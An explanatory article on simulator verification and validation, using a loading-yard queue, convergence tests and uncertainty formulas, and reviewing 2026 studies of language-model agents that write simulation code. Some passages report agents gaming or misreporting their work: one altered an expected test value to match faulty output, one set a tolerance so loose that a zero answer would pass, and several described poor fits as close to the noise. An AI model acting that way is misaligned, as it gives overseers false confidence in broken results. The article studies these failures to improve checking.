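# Verifying a simulator's code and validating the simulator against the real system

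## What a simulator is and the two questions asked of it

A simulator is a computer program that computes how a system would behave over time. Engineers use simulators to study aircraft, road junctions and power stations, and AI developers use them to train agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Specialists split the question of whether to believe a simulator's results into two. Verification means gathering evidence that the code correctly and accurately computes the model its builders chose. Validation means gathering evidence, by comparing the simulator with the real system, that it is accurate enough for its intended use, meaning the question or decision its results will inform.

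### From a loading yard to a number

A warehouse has a single unloading dock. Lorries arrive at random, five an hour on average, and wait in the yard until the crew is free. The manager is thinking of building a second dock and wants to know the average wait. The yard, lorries and crew make up the target system, which is the real system the simulator has to represent.

Before anyone writes code, an analyst decides what to keep and what to leave out. She assumes that lorries arrive independently of one another, that the crew takes them in order of arrival, and that unloading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes (a common textbook choice, in which short jobs are frequent and long ones increasingly rare). These rules and assumptions are the conceptual model. For a queue this simple, a standard formula gives the average wait W that the model implies:

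W = λ · E[S²] / (2 · (1 − λ · E[S]))

Here λ is the arrival rate, S is the unloading time, E[S] is its average and E[S²] is the average of its square. If λ is one lorry every 12 minutes, E[S] is 10 minutes and E[S²] is 200 minutes², the wait is 50 minutes.

A programmer then turns the conceptual model into code. Suppose the code stores unloading times as whole numbers and drops the fraction, so 7.9 minutes becomes 7. The average job shrinks by only half a minute, but a dock this close to capacity is sensitive to small changes, and the average wait in the simulator falls to about 38 minutes. The program runs without crashing, and 38 minutes looks plausible.

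The analyst's assumptions can be wrong even when the programmer has implemented them correctly, and proofreading the code won't reveal the error. Suppose that in the real yard eight lorries in nine carry pallets and take 5 minutes to unload, while the ninth carries loose cartons and takes 50. The average unloading time is still ten minutes, as she assumed, but E[S²] is now 300 and the real average wait is 75 minutes.

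Errors can also come from how a correct program is run. The predicted wait will be too short if the run starts with an empty yard and stops after one simulated morning, before the queue has had time to build. In simulators of moving fluids or machinery, a time step that is too long also makes the results inaccurate.

The figures for the yard are invented, but the mistake about unloading times is common. In *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent and Balci (2017) describe a doctoral project of the early 1970s in which Harold Anderson studied an experimental computer at an IBM research centre. The lengths of users' jobs varied too widely to fit the exponential distribution that the usual queueing formulas assumed, so Anderson built a simulator. When he compared it with the machine, he also found a programming error in the machine's own operating system, so a mismatch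 between a simulator and its target system does not by itself show where the fault is.

The yard's errors add up in a simple way. Write C for the output of the code, M for what the conceptual model implies, and R for what the target system does. Then

C − R = (C − M) + (M − R)

The first bracket is the implementation error, which comes from coding mistakes or numerical approximation. The second is the model error. For the yard, the sum is 38 − 75 = (38 − 50) + (50 − 75), or −37 = −12 − 25. Because M cancels, the identity holds for any output that is a number, whether or not the system involves queues. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, makes much the same distinction between numerical errors and conceptual modelling errors.

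Verification addresses the first bracket by checking whether the code's answer is close to the one the conceptual model implies. Validation addresses the second, but less directly. A manager with a stopwatch can compare only the simulator's 38 minutes with the real 75. The difference is the total error, and she can treat it as model error only if somebody has already shown that the implementation error is small. The two errors can also offset each other. If the programmer had rounded every unloading time up instead of down, the simulator would have printed a wait of just over 70 minutes, within five minutes of the truth, even though the code and the conceptual model were both still wrong.

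M is often hard to obtain. There is a formula for the yard, but modellers need simulators because they don't have formulas for everything.

### The standard definitions

Most later authors borrow their wording from *Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues, 1979), written by a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation. It distinguishes three elements: reality, the conceptual model and the "computerized model", meaning the program. It defines verification as "substantiation that a computerized model represents a conceptual model within specified limits of accuracy". Validation is substantiation that the program has "a satisfactory range of accuracy" for its intended application, within the conditions for which it has been tested and judged suitable. Judging whether the conceptual model itself is adequate has a separate name, qualification. That term did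 not catch on, and *Validation and Verification of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2004) treats the same task as a part of validation, calling it "conceptual model validation" to distinguish it from "operational validation" of the program's output.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) defines both terms for people who simulate the flow of air and other fluids. Verification covers the solution as well as the implementation, so a correct program run on too coarse a grid would not pass. Verifiers measure accuracy against benchmark solutions of simplified problems and make "no claim" about the real world. Validation means determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, which validators do by comparing its results with experimental data.

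For Schlesinger and his committee, a simulator is either satisfactory or it is not. The AIAA definition instead yields a measurement of accuracy, and somebody still has to decide whether that accuracy is good enough. Modellers call this decision accreditation when a responsible body makes it formally. Both definitions tie validation to a use, so, as Sargent points out, a model that has to answer several questions must be validated for each, and it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. A yard simulator might give the right average wait at five lorries an hour and still be useless for predicting the longest wait of the day or waits in the week before Christmas. Sargent also wants the required accuracy set before development starts or very early in it.

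In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) write that, in their field, "verification is primarily a mathematics issue; validation is primarily a physics issue". For a warehouse simulator, validation relies on measurements of the real operation, such as stopwatch timings taken in the yard.

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation and Testing*, adapts these questions to simulation by replacing "product" with "model". The two questions are easy to mix up, and Balci also gives a more practical test. If the assessor is comparing the model's behaviour with the system's behaviour, the activity is validation. Otherwise it is verification.

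His own example illustrates the test. Drivers in Blacksburg, Virginia, had complained about rush-hour waits at a road junction, and a contractor built a simulator to compare three timings for the traffic lights. The contractor measured the gaps between arriving vehicles, fitted probability distributions to them, and left out pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles because it judged their effect negligible. Checking that the program draws these gaps from the fitted distributions is verification, while checking that pedestrians have a negligible effect on the waits is validation, which can only be done by observing the junction.

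### How the two words came apart

Most dictionaries give "verification" and "validation" the same meaning, as the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* notes before giving them separate technical definitions. Early simulation modellers also used the words loosely. A 1966 textbook by Thomas Naylor and colleagues listed validation as the seventh step of a simulation study, then covered that step in a chapter called "The Problem of Verification". Naylor and Finger's *Verification of Computer Simulation Models* (1967) used "verifying" and "validating" for the same problem, and the techniques it considered included testing how well a model's output fits observed historical series. Nearly all of the work it describes is validation under the later definitions, and there was hardly a separate term for checking the code at the time.

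Sargent and Balci credit George Fishman and Philip Kiviat with perhaps the first clear distinction between verification and validation, in 1968. In their definitions, verification determines whether a model behaves as the experimenter assumes it does, and validation tests whether it reasonably approximates a real system. The distinction spread slowly, helped by political pressure. In 1974 the US Congress, uneasy partly because a national plan for energy independence relied on simulations, asked its General Accounting Office to find out whether the government's computer models were correct. The office published guidelines defining both terms in 1979, the same year as the Schlesinger committee's report, and by the mid-1980s the meanings had settled.

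At a simulation conference in 2016, Sargent asked vendors' staff how much checking was done on the models they helped to build. His impression was that, when no customer required it, about half the models got adequate verification and validation, a quarter got some but too little, and a quarter got none. He and Balci present these figures only as the result of informal conversations in the exhibition hall.

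Software engineers also use the words "verification" and "validation", but they validate against a different reference point. Under the IEEE software standard (2004), the people checking a program establish whether it satisfies "its intended use and user needs". NASA's software handbook likewise refers to the expectations of customers and users. A simulation modeller validates against the target system. The warehouse manager could get every report and screen she asked for and approve the software, even though the wait it shows her is half the real one. Validation in the software sense covers this error only if the stated needs include accuracy about the yard, so a supplier's statement that a simulator "has been validated" tells a buyer little unless the supplier specifies what it was validated against.

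### Agents trained inside a simulator

In the uses described so far, a person reads the simulator's output and makes the decision. Reinforcement learning methods instead train a program, called an agent, to make the decisions itself through trial and error in the simulator.

Suppose the manager wants an agent to choose which lorry the crew unloads next. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*: which lorries are waiting, for how long, and which of them are refrigerated. It picks an *action*, here the next lorry to call. The simulator computes the state that follows and a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. The designer might subtract one point for every minute an ordinary lorry waits and three for every minute a refrigerated one does. The rule by which the agent goes from what it observes to what it does is its *policy*. A training algorithm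 runs this loop many thousands of times and adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent might learn to call refrigerated lorries first unless an ordinary one has been standing for a very long time. Nobody has to write that rule down. An agent that works in software learns in the same way, with a mock online shop or a simulated customer in place of the yard.

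Developers do this in a simulator because a policy acts almost at random early in training, and no manager would let it run a real dock. Mistakes in a simulator do no damage. The program can handle months of lorries in the time a real crew takes to handle a few, and developers can run many copies at once and replay the same difficult moment as often as they like. They can also simulate events they could not stage in reality. Oberkampf and Trucano, writing about engineering design in general, mention the failure of a nuclear plant's full-scale containment building and a fire spreading through a high-rise.

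An agent whose policy was learned or selected by its score in a simulator is a simulation-trained agent. Any difference between its performance there and its performance in the target system is the sim-to-real gap. If the training and the tests have both taken place in the simulator, the developer has not measured that gap, and the case for letting the agent loose on the real dock tends to run as follows:

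1. The simulator is correct.
2. The agent succeeds in the simulator.
3. Therefore the agent is reliable.

The word "correct" has two meanings here. If it means that the code computes the conceptual model, the conclusion does not follow. In the yard example, suppose the programmer fixes the rounding fault, so that the implementation error is practically zero, and the manager accepts any agent that keeps the average wait under an hour. The agent cannot tell in advance how long a lorry will take to unload, and refrigeration does not affect the unloading time. Changing the order of the queue therefore does not change the overall average wait, provided that the crew never stands idle while a lorry waits. The agent passes in the simulator with an average wait of 50 minutes, but the same policy produces 75 minutes in the real yard and fails. A test that an agent passes in the simulator and fails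 in the target system is called a false clearance.

The third line follows only if we add the premise that, in the situations the agent's choices will bring about, the simulator matches the target system closely enough for success in the simulator to predict success in the target system.

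## Verifying that the code computes the intended model

Verification has two parts. Code verification checks for mistakes in the program and its algorithm, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run. In the loading yard, code verification would reveal the dropped fractions, and solution verification would show that a one-morning run from an empty yard is too short. Roy explains in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that developers can generally verify the code once for a given set of options, but must verify the solution again for each run that differs significantly from earlier ones.

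### Unit tests, conservation checks and known answers

A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output the tester already knows. In the yard example, a tester could draw 100,000 unloading times from the routine that generates them and compare their average with the ten minutes in the conceptual model. The faulty routine would give an average of about 9.5 minutes. An average of that many draws typically varies by only about two seconds by chance, so the half-minute difference would be easy to detect.

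Parts that work separately can still be joined wrongly, so a conservation check tests the whole program. Every lorry that has entered the yard must have left, be waiting or be at the dock, and a program that loses lorries fails. The yard program with the rounding fault passes because it accounts for every lorry, even though it unloads them too fast. In structural mechanics, engineers check that forces balance and energy is consistent. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that write simulation code, lists these checks among others. It also requires each test to pass on a correct program and fail on programs with known faults.

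After each change, developers rerun regression tests, which compare the new output with that of an earlier version. These tests catch unintended changes but not mistakes that were already in the first version. Roy advises covering as much of the code as possible. Gaps in coverage matter partly because an agent trained in the simulator may find and exploit a coding error in untested code.

Comparing the whole program with an exact solution is a more demanding test. The yard has a formula, so a long run that gives 38 minutes where the formula gives 50 exposes the fault. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tested their open-source factory simulator, SimuLean, this way. They ran each reference model 100 times and compared the averages with 15 values from queueing theory. Twelve of those values fell inside the simulator's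 95% confidence intervals. For the other three, which shared one sample of arrivals, the simulated averages were within 0.5% of the theoretical values.

Exact solutions are scarce for complicated equations, and those that exist often rely on simplifications that leave part of the code untested. Roy gives the example of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, so the diffusion term, which depends on the curvature of the speed profile, is zero. If the code made this term ten times too large, its output would still match the exact solution.

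### Refining the step

Many simulators advance in small steps of time, and the error from those steps can hide a coding mistake. Take the equation y′ = −y, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. If y starts at 1, its exact value at time t = 1 is e⁻¹, or 0.3679. Euler's method, the simplest way to compute it, treats the rate of change as constant during each step of length h:

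yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − h·yₙ

A Taylor series shows how fast the error should shrink:

y(t + h) = y(t) + h·y′(t) + (h²/2)·y″(t) + …

Euler's method keeps the first two terms on the right, so each step adds an error roughly proportional to h². Getting from 0 to 1 takes 1/h steps, which makes the total error roughly proportional to h, so halving the step should halve the error. Mathematicians call such a method first-order.

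Now suppose that the programmer types the rate as 0.9 instead of 1. The two programs give these values for y(1):

| Step | Correct code | Distance from 0.3679 | Rate miscoded as 0.9 | Distance from 0.3679 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 | 0.3894 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 | 0.3982 | 0.0303 |
| 0.025 | 0.3632 | 0.0046 | 0.4024 | 0.0345 |

At a step of 0.1, the two programs' errors are almost the same size, and either could be mistaken for the ordinary inaccuracy of a coarse step, so a single run would not have revealed the coding mistake. Halving the step halves the correct program's error but increases the miscoded program's error.

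Roy gives a formula for the rate at which the error shrinks, called the observed order of accuracy:

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(r)

Here E_coarse and E_fine are the errors with the larger and smaller step, and r is the ratio between the steps. For the first two rows, p is about 1.03 for the correct program, close to the theoretical 1, and about −0.5 for the miscoded one.

Roy ranks four ways of judging code, from weakest to strictest: asking an expert whether the output looks right, measuring the error against a known answer, checking that the error shrinks with refinement, and checking that it shrinks at the expected rate. The last is the most sensitive to mistakes. In a second-order method, for example, halving the step should quarter the error. If a mistake at the boundary causes the error only to halve, the program still approaches the right answer, so the mistake shows up only in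 the rate. But a wrong rate doesn't prove the code is faulty. The steps may still be too coarse for the theory to apply, or the solution may not be smooth enough. Rounding can also distort the result, so Roy wants rounding error to be at least 100 times smaller than the error under study.

All of this depends on knowing the exact answer. Someone who had only the miscoded program's outputs would see them rise by 0.0088 and then by 0.0042, as expected when a first-order method converges. But they are converging to 0.4066, the correct solution of the equation that was coded by mistake.

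Users doing solution verification normally have no known answer to compare against, since they run the simulator to find it. They can estimate the error from the gap between runs using Richardson extrapolation. For a first-order method and a halved step, the error in the finer run roughly equals the gap. The correct program's first two runs differ by 0.0098, which is close to the true error of 0.0094. For the miscoded program, the estimate is 0.0088 but the true error is 0.0303. Users can therefore trust the estimate only if somebody has already verified the code.

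The yard simulator has no time step to refine because it jumps from one event to the next. Its numerical error comes from chance and from starting each run with an empty yard. The analyst can reduce the error from the empty start by discarding the early part of each run, and the chance error by averaging over many runs, but halving the chance error takes four times as many runs.

### Manufactured solutions

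When nobody can solve the equations exactly, a tester can use the method of manufactured solutions, choosing a solution first and then altering the equations so that it satisfies them. Roy credits Patrick Roache and Stanly Steinberg with first proposing this method, combined with refinement, as a way to verify code.

The decay equation shows how it works. Suppose the tester picks Y(t) = 1 + t². It does not satisfy y′ = −y, because its rate of change is 2t and the equation requires −(1 + t²). The tester adds the difference, s(t) = 2t + 1 + t², to the equation:

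y′ = −y + s(t)

Now 1 + t² is an exact solution by construction, and its value at t = 1 is 2. The tester adds s(t) to the program and refines the step as before. With steps of 0.1 and 0.05, the correct code gives 1.9349 and 1.9679, so its error falls from 0.065 to 0.032. The code with the rate of 0.9 gives 2.0242 and 2.0590, so its error grows from 0.024 to 0.059. At the coarser step, the faulty code is closer to the exact value than the correct code because the error from the step size and the error from the wrong rate partly cancel.

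The chosen solution should be smooth and exercise every term in the equations. It does not have to be physically realistic, and Roy says a realistic one is often undesirable. A straight line would be a poor choice here because Euler's method reproduces straight lines exactly, so the correct code would have no error for the tester to measure shrinking as the step size is reduced.

Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also used blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it can and cannot expose. It cannot expose a mistake that only slows the program, for instance, because the order stays the same. The method also does not check the user's input, so a verified solver will accurately solve the wrong problem if the input file describes one.

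### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every case, not only those somebody has tested, but in 2004 Roy thought that a formal proof of a simulation code's correctness was "probably not forthcoming". In *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011) published one for a small C program. They believed it was the first numerical program of this kind to be fully machine-checked.

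The program computes how a sound wave travels along a line, using the one-dimensional wave equation

∂²u/∂t² = c² · ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the disturbance, x is the position and c is the speed of the wave. It calculates u only at regularly spaced points and times, by a second-order method. There are therefore two sources of numerical error: the spacing of the grid and the rounding of each number the computer stores.

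The team added comments to the program that stated mathematically what it should compute. The tool Frama-C turned the program and the comments into a list of theorems that together guarantee the program does what the comments say. Other tools proved many of the routine theorems automatically. The team wrote the harder proofs in Coq, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every logical step.

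Researchers proved that a numerical method for solving the wave equation converges to the exact solution, and they bounded both the method's error and the rounding error. They also proved that the program implementing the method never reads outside its arrays or produces a number too large to store. Together, these results guarantee that the computed values are close to the exact solution.

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) state in *Trusting Computations* that they take the wave equation as given and do not ask whether it suits the physical phenomenon. The equation above has no term for energy lost to friction, but the proof still holds if a real wave loses energy this way. In the notation of the yard example, the proof bounds C − M but not M − R.

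A proof also covers only the source code, so a faulty compiler or processor could still produce a wrong answer. The specification may itself be wrong or incomplete. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator specified only as returning a value between 0 and 1. A program that always returned the same number in that range would provably meet that specification. In the decay example, a programmer who wrote 0.9 in both the code and the specification could still prove the code correct.

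Boldo and colleagues call their program "very simple", but the proof still took specialist work. Most simulators will have to rely on tests for some time.

### Programs that run and solve the wrong problem

Many developers check only that the program runs and its output looks plausible, which is much weaker evidence. This matters more now that language models write simulators, because a successful run is an easy signal to feed back to the model. Several studies from 2026 measured how many errors this signal misses.

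In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write input files for MOOSE, an established program for simulating physical processes such as heat and fluid flow. Each block in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations, so the researchers could work out which equations a file encoded and compare them with the intended ones. Each of the 220 cases in their benchmark, MooseBench, has a reference file written by an expert. They scored each generated file from 0 to 1 on how well its equations, boundary conditions and starting conditions matched the reference, and counted any file below 0.85 as solving the wrong physics.

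In one set-up, a language model repaired its file using only the error messages from attempted runs. After the repairs, the file ran but had the wrong physics in 40.0% of all cases for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in 39.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Repairing a file this way can introduce the fault, because the language model may delete a block that refers to something undefined. In one example, the deleted block described change over time, so the file ran but solved for a steady state.

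The researchers also tried telling the language model where the equations in its file differed from those it had extracted from the request. The share of runnable but wrong files fell to between 27.7% and 31.4%. However, if the model misinterprets the request, this check compares its file with equations based on the same misinterpretation.

MooseBench counted a file as runnable if MOOSE started solving before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of the simulations that passed may have failed later. But Song and colleagues also built 30 pairs of simulations, each with one correct version and one with a deliberate error, and ran them in full. All of them converged, and the execution checks detected none of the errors.

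Programs that finish their analyses can be wrong too, as Xue, He and colleagues (2026) found in *OceanCoder*. They trained a language model to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. They inspected 100 of its programs by hand against the task requirements and judged 48 valid and 52 invalid. Execution checks alone accepted 70, including 22 of the invalid ones. Of those 22, 16 set up the wrong physical system and six extracted the wrong result from a correctly configured simulation.

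One task was to simulate lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed on two lines. The generated program modelled the lines as thinner, lighter and less stiff than specified. It ran to the end, but the load touched down almost a second early and the peak contact force was 37% too high. In another case the program reported a force of +607.23 kilonewtons instead of −607.23.

The full verifier, which also checked the settings and the outputs, agreed with the human inspectors on all 100 programs. A plain comparison of raw outputs rejected 13 valid programs, mostly because of differences in labels that had no physical meaning. The audit covered programs from one partly trained model, so 22 in 100 is not a general error rate for language models.

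A model built with a well-tested simulator can still differ from the intended one. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had verified SimuLean's engine before they asked AI agents to build factory models with it. Claude Opus 5.5 built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts on 18 tasks. In two of the 15 failures, the agent ran out of tokens and left no model. In the other 13, the model built and ran without any warning but gave wrong results.

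Some of the errors were small misreadings of how a factory works. In one task, an operator and two machines were supposed to stop for a break, but the agent stopped only the machines. The simulator therefore counted the break as working time and reported that the operator was busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, although the number of finished parts was correct. Other failures came from an ambiguous request, which mentioned that demand had doubled when the starting model already included the increase. Every attempt doubled demand again, and a human modeller might well have done the same.

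To find out what would catch such mistakes, the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models. Checking that the model built and completed a short run caught four. Eight checks of the model's behaviour, such as whether items were conserved, caught 11. Comparing the results with those of a reference model caught 32 and missed 13. The behavioural checks did better on the agents' own silent errors, flagging 16 of 30 across all the experiments, but the researchers had designed those checks after seeing how the agents failed. The checks also wrongly flagged 21 of 207 valid models.

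### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent can write tests for its program as well as run it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied how well this works for finite-element programs, which divide a solid object into small pieces and calculate how it deforms. They gave agents 17 tasks, let them run and revise their code, and compared the submitted programs with their own reference implementations on preset inputs. Of 926 submissions, 249 failed.

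The researchers then examined how the agents had checked those 249 programs. In 73.1% of cases, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol tested one solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh. In 70.3% of cases, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. A case could fall into both groups.

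In 28.5% of the cases, the test shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption with the program. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its code and the expected results in its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. The same model once replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test with such a wide tolerance that an answer of zero would have passed.

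These percentages describe only failed submissions, so they do not measure how often an agent's passing tests are misleading. Language models also did the final sorting into categories, with a fourth model settling the 145 cases where three others disagreed. The individual examples are easier to trust because each pairs a passing test with a specific failure.

One remedy is to have someone else test the code. In an exploratory experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. Only six of their 85 submissions failed, compared with ten when the roles were reversed. In one reversed run, Fable's first program matched an exact solution for a uniformly stretched object to within about 10⁻¹¹, yet it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests on other loads and meshes. After two corrections, it passed both Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

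It is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the roles and how much from the ability to execute and revise code, because Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable alone with that ability. Still, an independent tester addresses a weakness in the failed runs, where an agent's misunderstanding affected both the program and the test.

### What counted as the right answer

Each of these studies needed a reference to decide which programs were wrong. Song and colleagues used input files written by experts, and Xue and colleagues used human inspection against the written task. Hamdi and colleagues used their own finite-element programs, while Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira used their own factory models. None of these references was the target system. "Wrong physics" on MooseBench means physics that differs from the expert's file, and a program that matches the file could still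 mispredict a real reactor. Xue and colleagues raise the same caveat about conditions at sea. Comparing a generated simulator with recorded history would provide evidence about the target system, but that is a form of validation rather than verification.

A reference can also contain a coding mistake. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira asked agents to rebuild a published simulator of a welding workshop that makes parts for offshore wind turbines. The published version, built by experts, gave 4.84 working days for each turbine foundation. Three programs that an agent wrote from scratch all gave times about 6% longer. The researchers traced the gap to the experts' model, in which one welding-preparation job occupied the wrong crane. After they corrected it, the model gave 4.98 days, and nine new agent-built versions agreed with it to within 0.4%. The researchers established, without timing any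 work in a real workshop, that the simulators now computed the same model.

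## Validating the simulator against the real system

Validating the yard simulator requires measurements from the real dock, although not everyone in the field accepts that validation needs such data. Roache (2008) writes in *Validation* that "no experimental data means no validation." He thinks those who disagree want the approval that the word "validation" implies without the work of obtaining the data.

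### One simulator, two uses

Suppose the programmer has fixed the rounding fault, so the simulator now gives the 50-minute wait that the conceptual model implies. The manager wonders whether the crew has time for other work, so she needs to know what share of the day it spends unloading. That share is the arrival rate times the average unloading time, λ · E[S] = 10/12, or 83%. The simulator and the real yard agree on this share because the analyst got the average unloading time right.

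The manager also wants to tell hauliers how long their drivers will wait. The simulator predicts 50 minutes, but drivers at the real yard wait 75, because the wait also depends on how much unloading times vary, and the analyst got that variation wrong. The simulator is therefore valid for planning the crew's day but not for advising hauliers.

The accuracy needed also depends on the use. Roache gives the example of base pressure, the air pressure behind a moving body such as a missile, where agreement to within 5% may be adequate for one application but not for another. According to *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) also tied validation to a particular use in its first standard on the subject, V&V 10 (2006).

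Roache objects that modellers can do useful validation with no specific use in mind. In 2008, for example, they were still testing flow simulators against measurements published in 1985 of turbulent air behind a step. Modellers can learn from such a comparison how accurate a simulator is, but they can't judge whether it is accurate enough until someone specifies a use.

### A validation experiment step by step

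The modellers begin by choosing the quantity to compare. For the hauliers it is the average wait, and for a simulator that ranks robot controllers it might be the correlation between simulated and real scores. A poor choice can lead modellers to reject a useful simulator. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had language-model agents build models of a real switching magnet from laboratory recordings. Of the 35 attempts, only one met the limit on average deviation over a whole recording, but 14 passed on each of nine features that matter in a switch, such as closing times and peak speeds.

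The two measures disagreed because a recording of a switch has sharp edges, so a model that switches a fraction of a millisecond early has a large average deviation even if it gets everything else right. The magnet's builder rated 28 of the models from their charts without seeing the scores, and the ratings fell as the number of missed features rose (rank correlation −0.80). But the list was lenient, passing five of the seven models that the builder judged "not good" overall.

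The next step is to set the required accuracy. Sargent wants this done early, but Roache thinks a limit fixed in advance ties the validation too closely to one project. He would report the level of agreement and let whoever uses the simulator decide whether it is close enough. Frochte and Schmidt's results support stating the limit early, at least when the modeller is a language model. In four other tasks, they told the agents how noisy the measurements were but not how close a fit had to be. Of the 48 models that followed the building rules but did not fit well enough, 40 already missed the limit on the data the agents had used for fitting. In 11 of those 40 cases, the agent described the fit as close to the noise when its own figures showed otherwise. One agent reported an error of 0.858 amperes where the noise was 0.5 amperes, but concluded that all its errors were "at or just above the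 noise floor".

Frochte and Schmidt then repeated some of these tasks with the limit stated. The error could be at most √2 times the noise, which means the model's own systematic error could be no larger than the noise. Thirteen of 24 attempts passed, compared with none of nine under the original wording. Some of the 24 also included an instruction to repair a poor fit, and the researchers had picked tasks on which these agents usually failed, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

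Next, the modellers measure the target system. At the yard, an observer would note when each lorry arrives and when the crew starts on it. This takes longer than it would if the waits were independent, because a single slow load of cartons can delay a dozen lorries behind it. A thousand recorded waits therefore carry much less information than a thousand independent ones would.

The modellers then run the simulator under the conditions they measured. If three lorries were left over from the night before, the simulated day must also start with three. Sargent (2005), in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, describes feeding recorded events from the real system into the simulator, so that both have the same arrivals. The conditions should also match the simulator's intended use. ASME's teaching module *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a city traffic model, which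 modellers should test on data from rush hour, not from a quiet Sunday morning.

The remaining step is to compare the simulator's result with the real system's. In the yard, the difference is 50 − 75 = −25 minutes, but some of that could come from stopwatch error, the simulator's numerical error or the values the analyst entered.

### From a difference to an estimate of the model error

ASME's V&V 20 standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, first published in 2009, gives a method for separating these errors. In *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, Hugh Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, traces the method to a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s. Its researchers wanted to know whether designers of the next naval vessels could rely on simulated water flow, so they compared two simulation codes with experiments on models in three towing tanks.

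Write S for the simulator's result and D for the measured value. The comparison error is

E = S − D

The yard example split the difference between the code's output and reality into implementation error and model error. V&V 20 adds the error in the measurement, and also treats errors in the simulator's inputs separately:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

Here δ_num is the numerical error, δ_input is the error from inexact input values such as a weight or a temperature, and δ_D is the measurement error, which has a minus sign because D is subtracted from S. The remaining term, δ_model, is the model error, which the modellers want to find.

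Nobody knows the exact value of these errors, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. They express the estimate as a standard uncertainty u, which works like a standard deviation, and combine the three uncertainties into the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The formula adds squares because independent errors tend to partly cancel. It needs extra terms if the simulation and the measurement share a source of error, for example if both use a reading from the same thermometer. The model error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

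Suppose the warehouse wants to buy an electric tug, and a simulator predicts that pulling a loaded trolley takes 105 newtons. A force gauge shows 100. The numerical uncertainty is 1 newton, and the uncertainties in the inputs and in the measurement are 2 newtons each. Then

E = 105 − 100 = 5 N

u_val = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3 N

so the model error probably lies between 2 and 8 newtons. "Probably" means about two times in three if the combined error follows a bell curve. For 95% confidence, engineers multiply u_val by a coverage factor of about 2, and the interval widens to between −1 and 11 newtons. It now includes zero, so at that level of confidence they can't rule out that the model is exactly right.

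If the buyer needs the model error to be under 10 newtons, only the narrow interval meets the limit. The engineers could try a better force gauge. If it gave the same reading with half the uncertainty, u_val would fall to about 2.45 newtons and the 95% interval would run from 0.1 to 9.9 newtons, just inside the limit.

A poor gauge makes it easier to find agreement. If its uncertainty were 20 newtons, the difference of 5 would lie well within u_val, and a careless engineer might report that the simulator and experiment agreed, even though the model error could be anywhere between about −15 and 25 newtons. In this case, according to Coleman's guidance, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, so it could still be large if they are. When E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E.

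The term u_num comes from verification, but estimating it won't reveal a coding mistake, as the decay example showed. If such a mistake had added 5 newtons to the trolley simulator's answer, the engineers would have attributed all 5 to the model and looked for missing friction. V&V 10 therefore requires verification before validation.

The input term can be surprisingly large. To estimate it, engineers work out how much the result changes when an input changes slightly, and multiply by the uncertainty of that input. With several independent inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, the formula is

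u_input² = (∂S/∂X₁)² · u_X₁² + (∂S/∂X₂)² · u_X₂² + …

In the yard simulator, each extra minute of average unloading time adds about 35 minutes to the average wait, at least for small changes around ten minutes. If the analyst knows the average unloading time only to within 0.2 minutes, her input uncertainty is 35 × 0.2 = 7 minutes of waiting. Unloading times in the real yard have a standard deviation of about 14 minutes, so even for that precision she would have to time some 5,000 lorries, which would take a thousand hours at five arrivals an hour.

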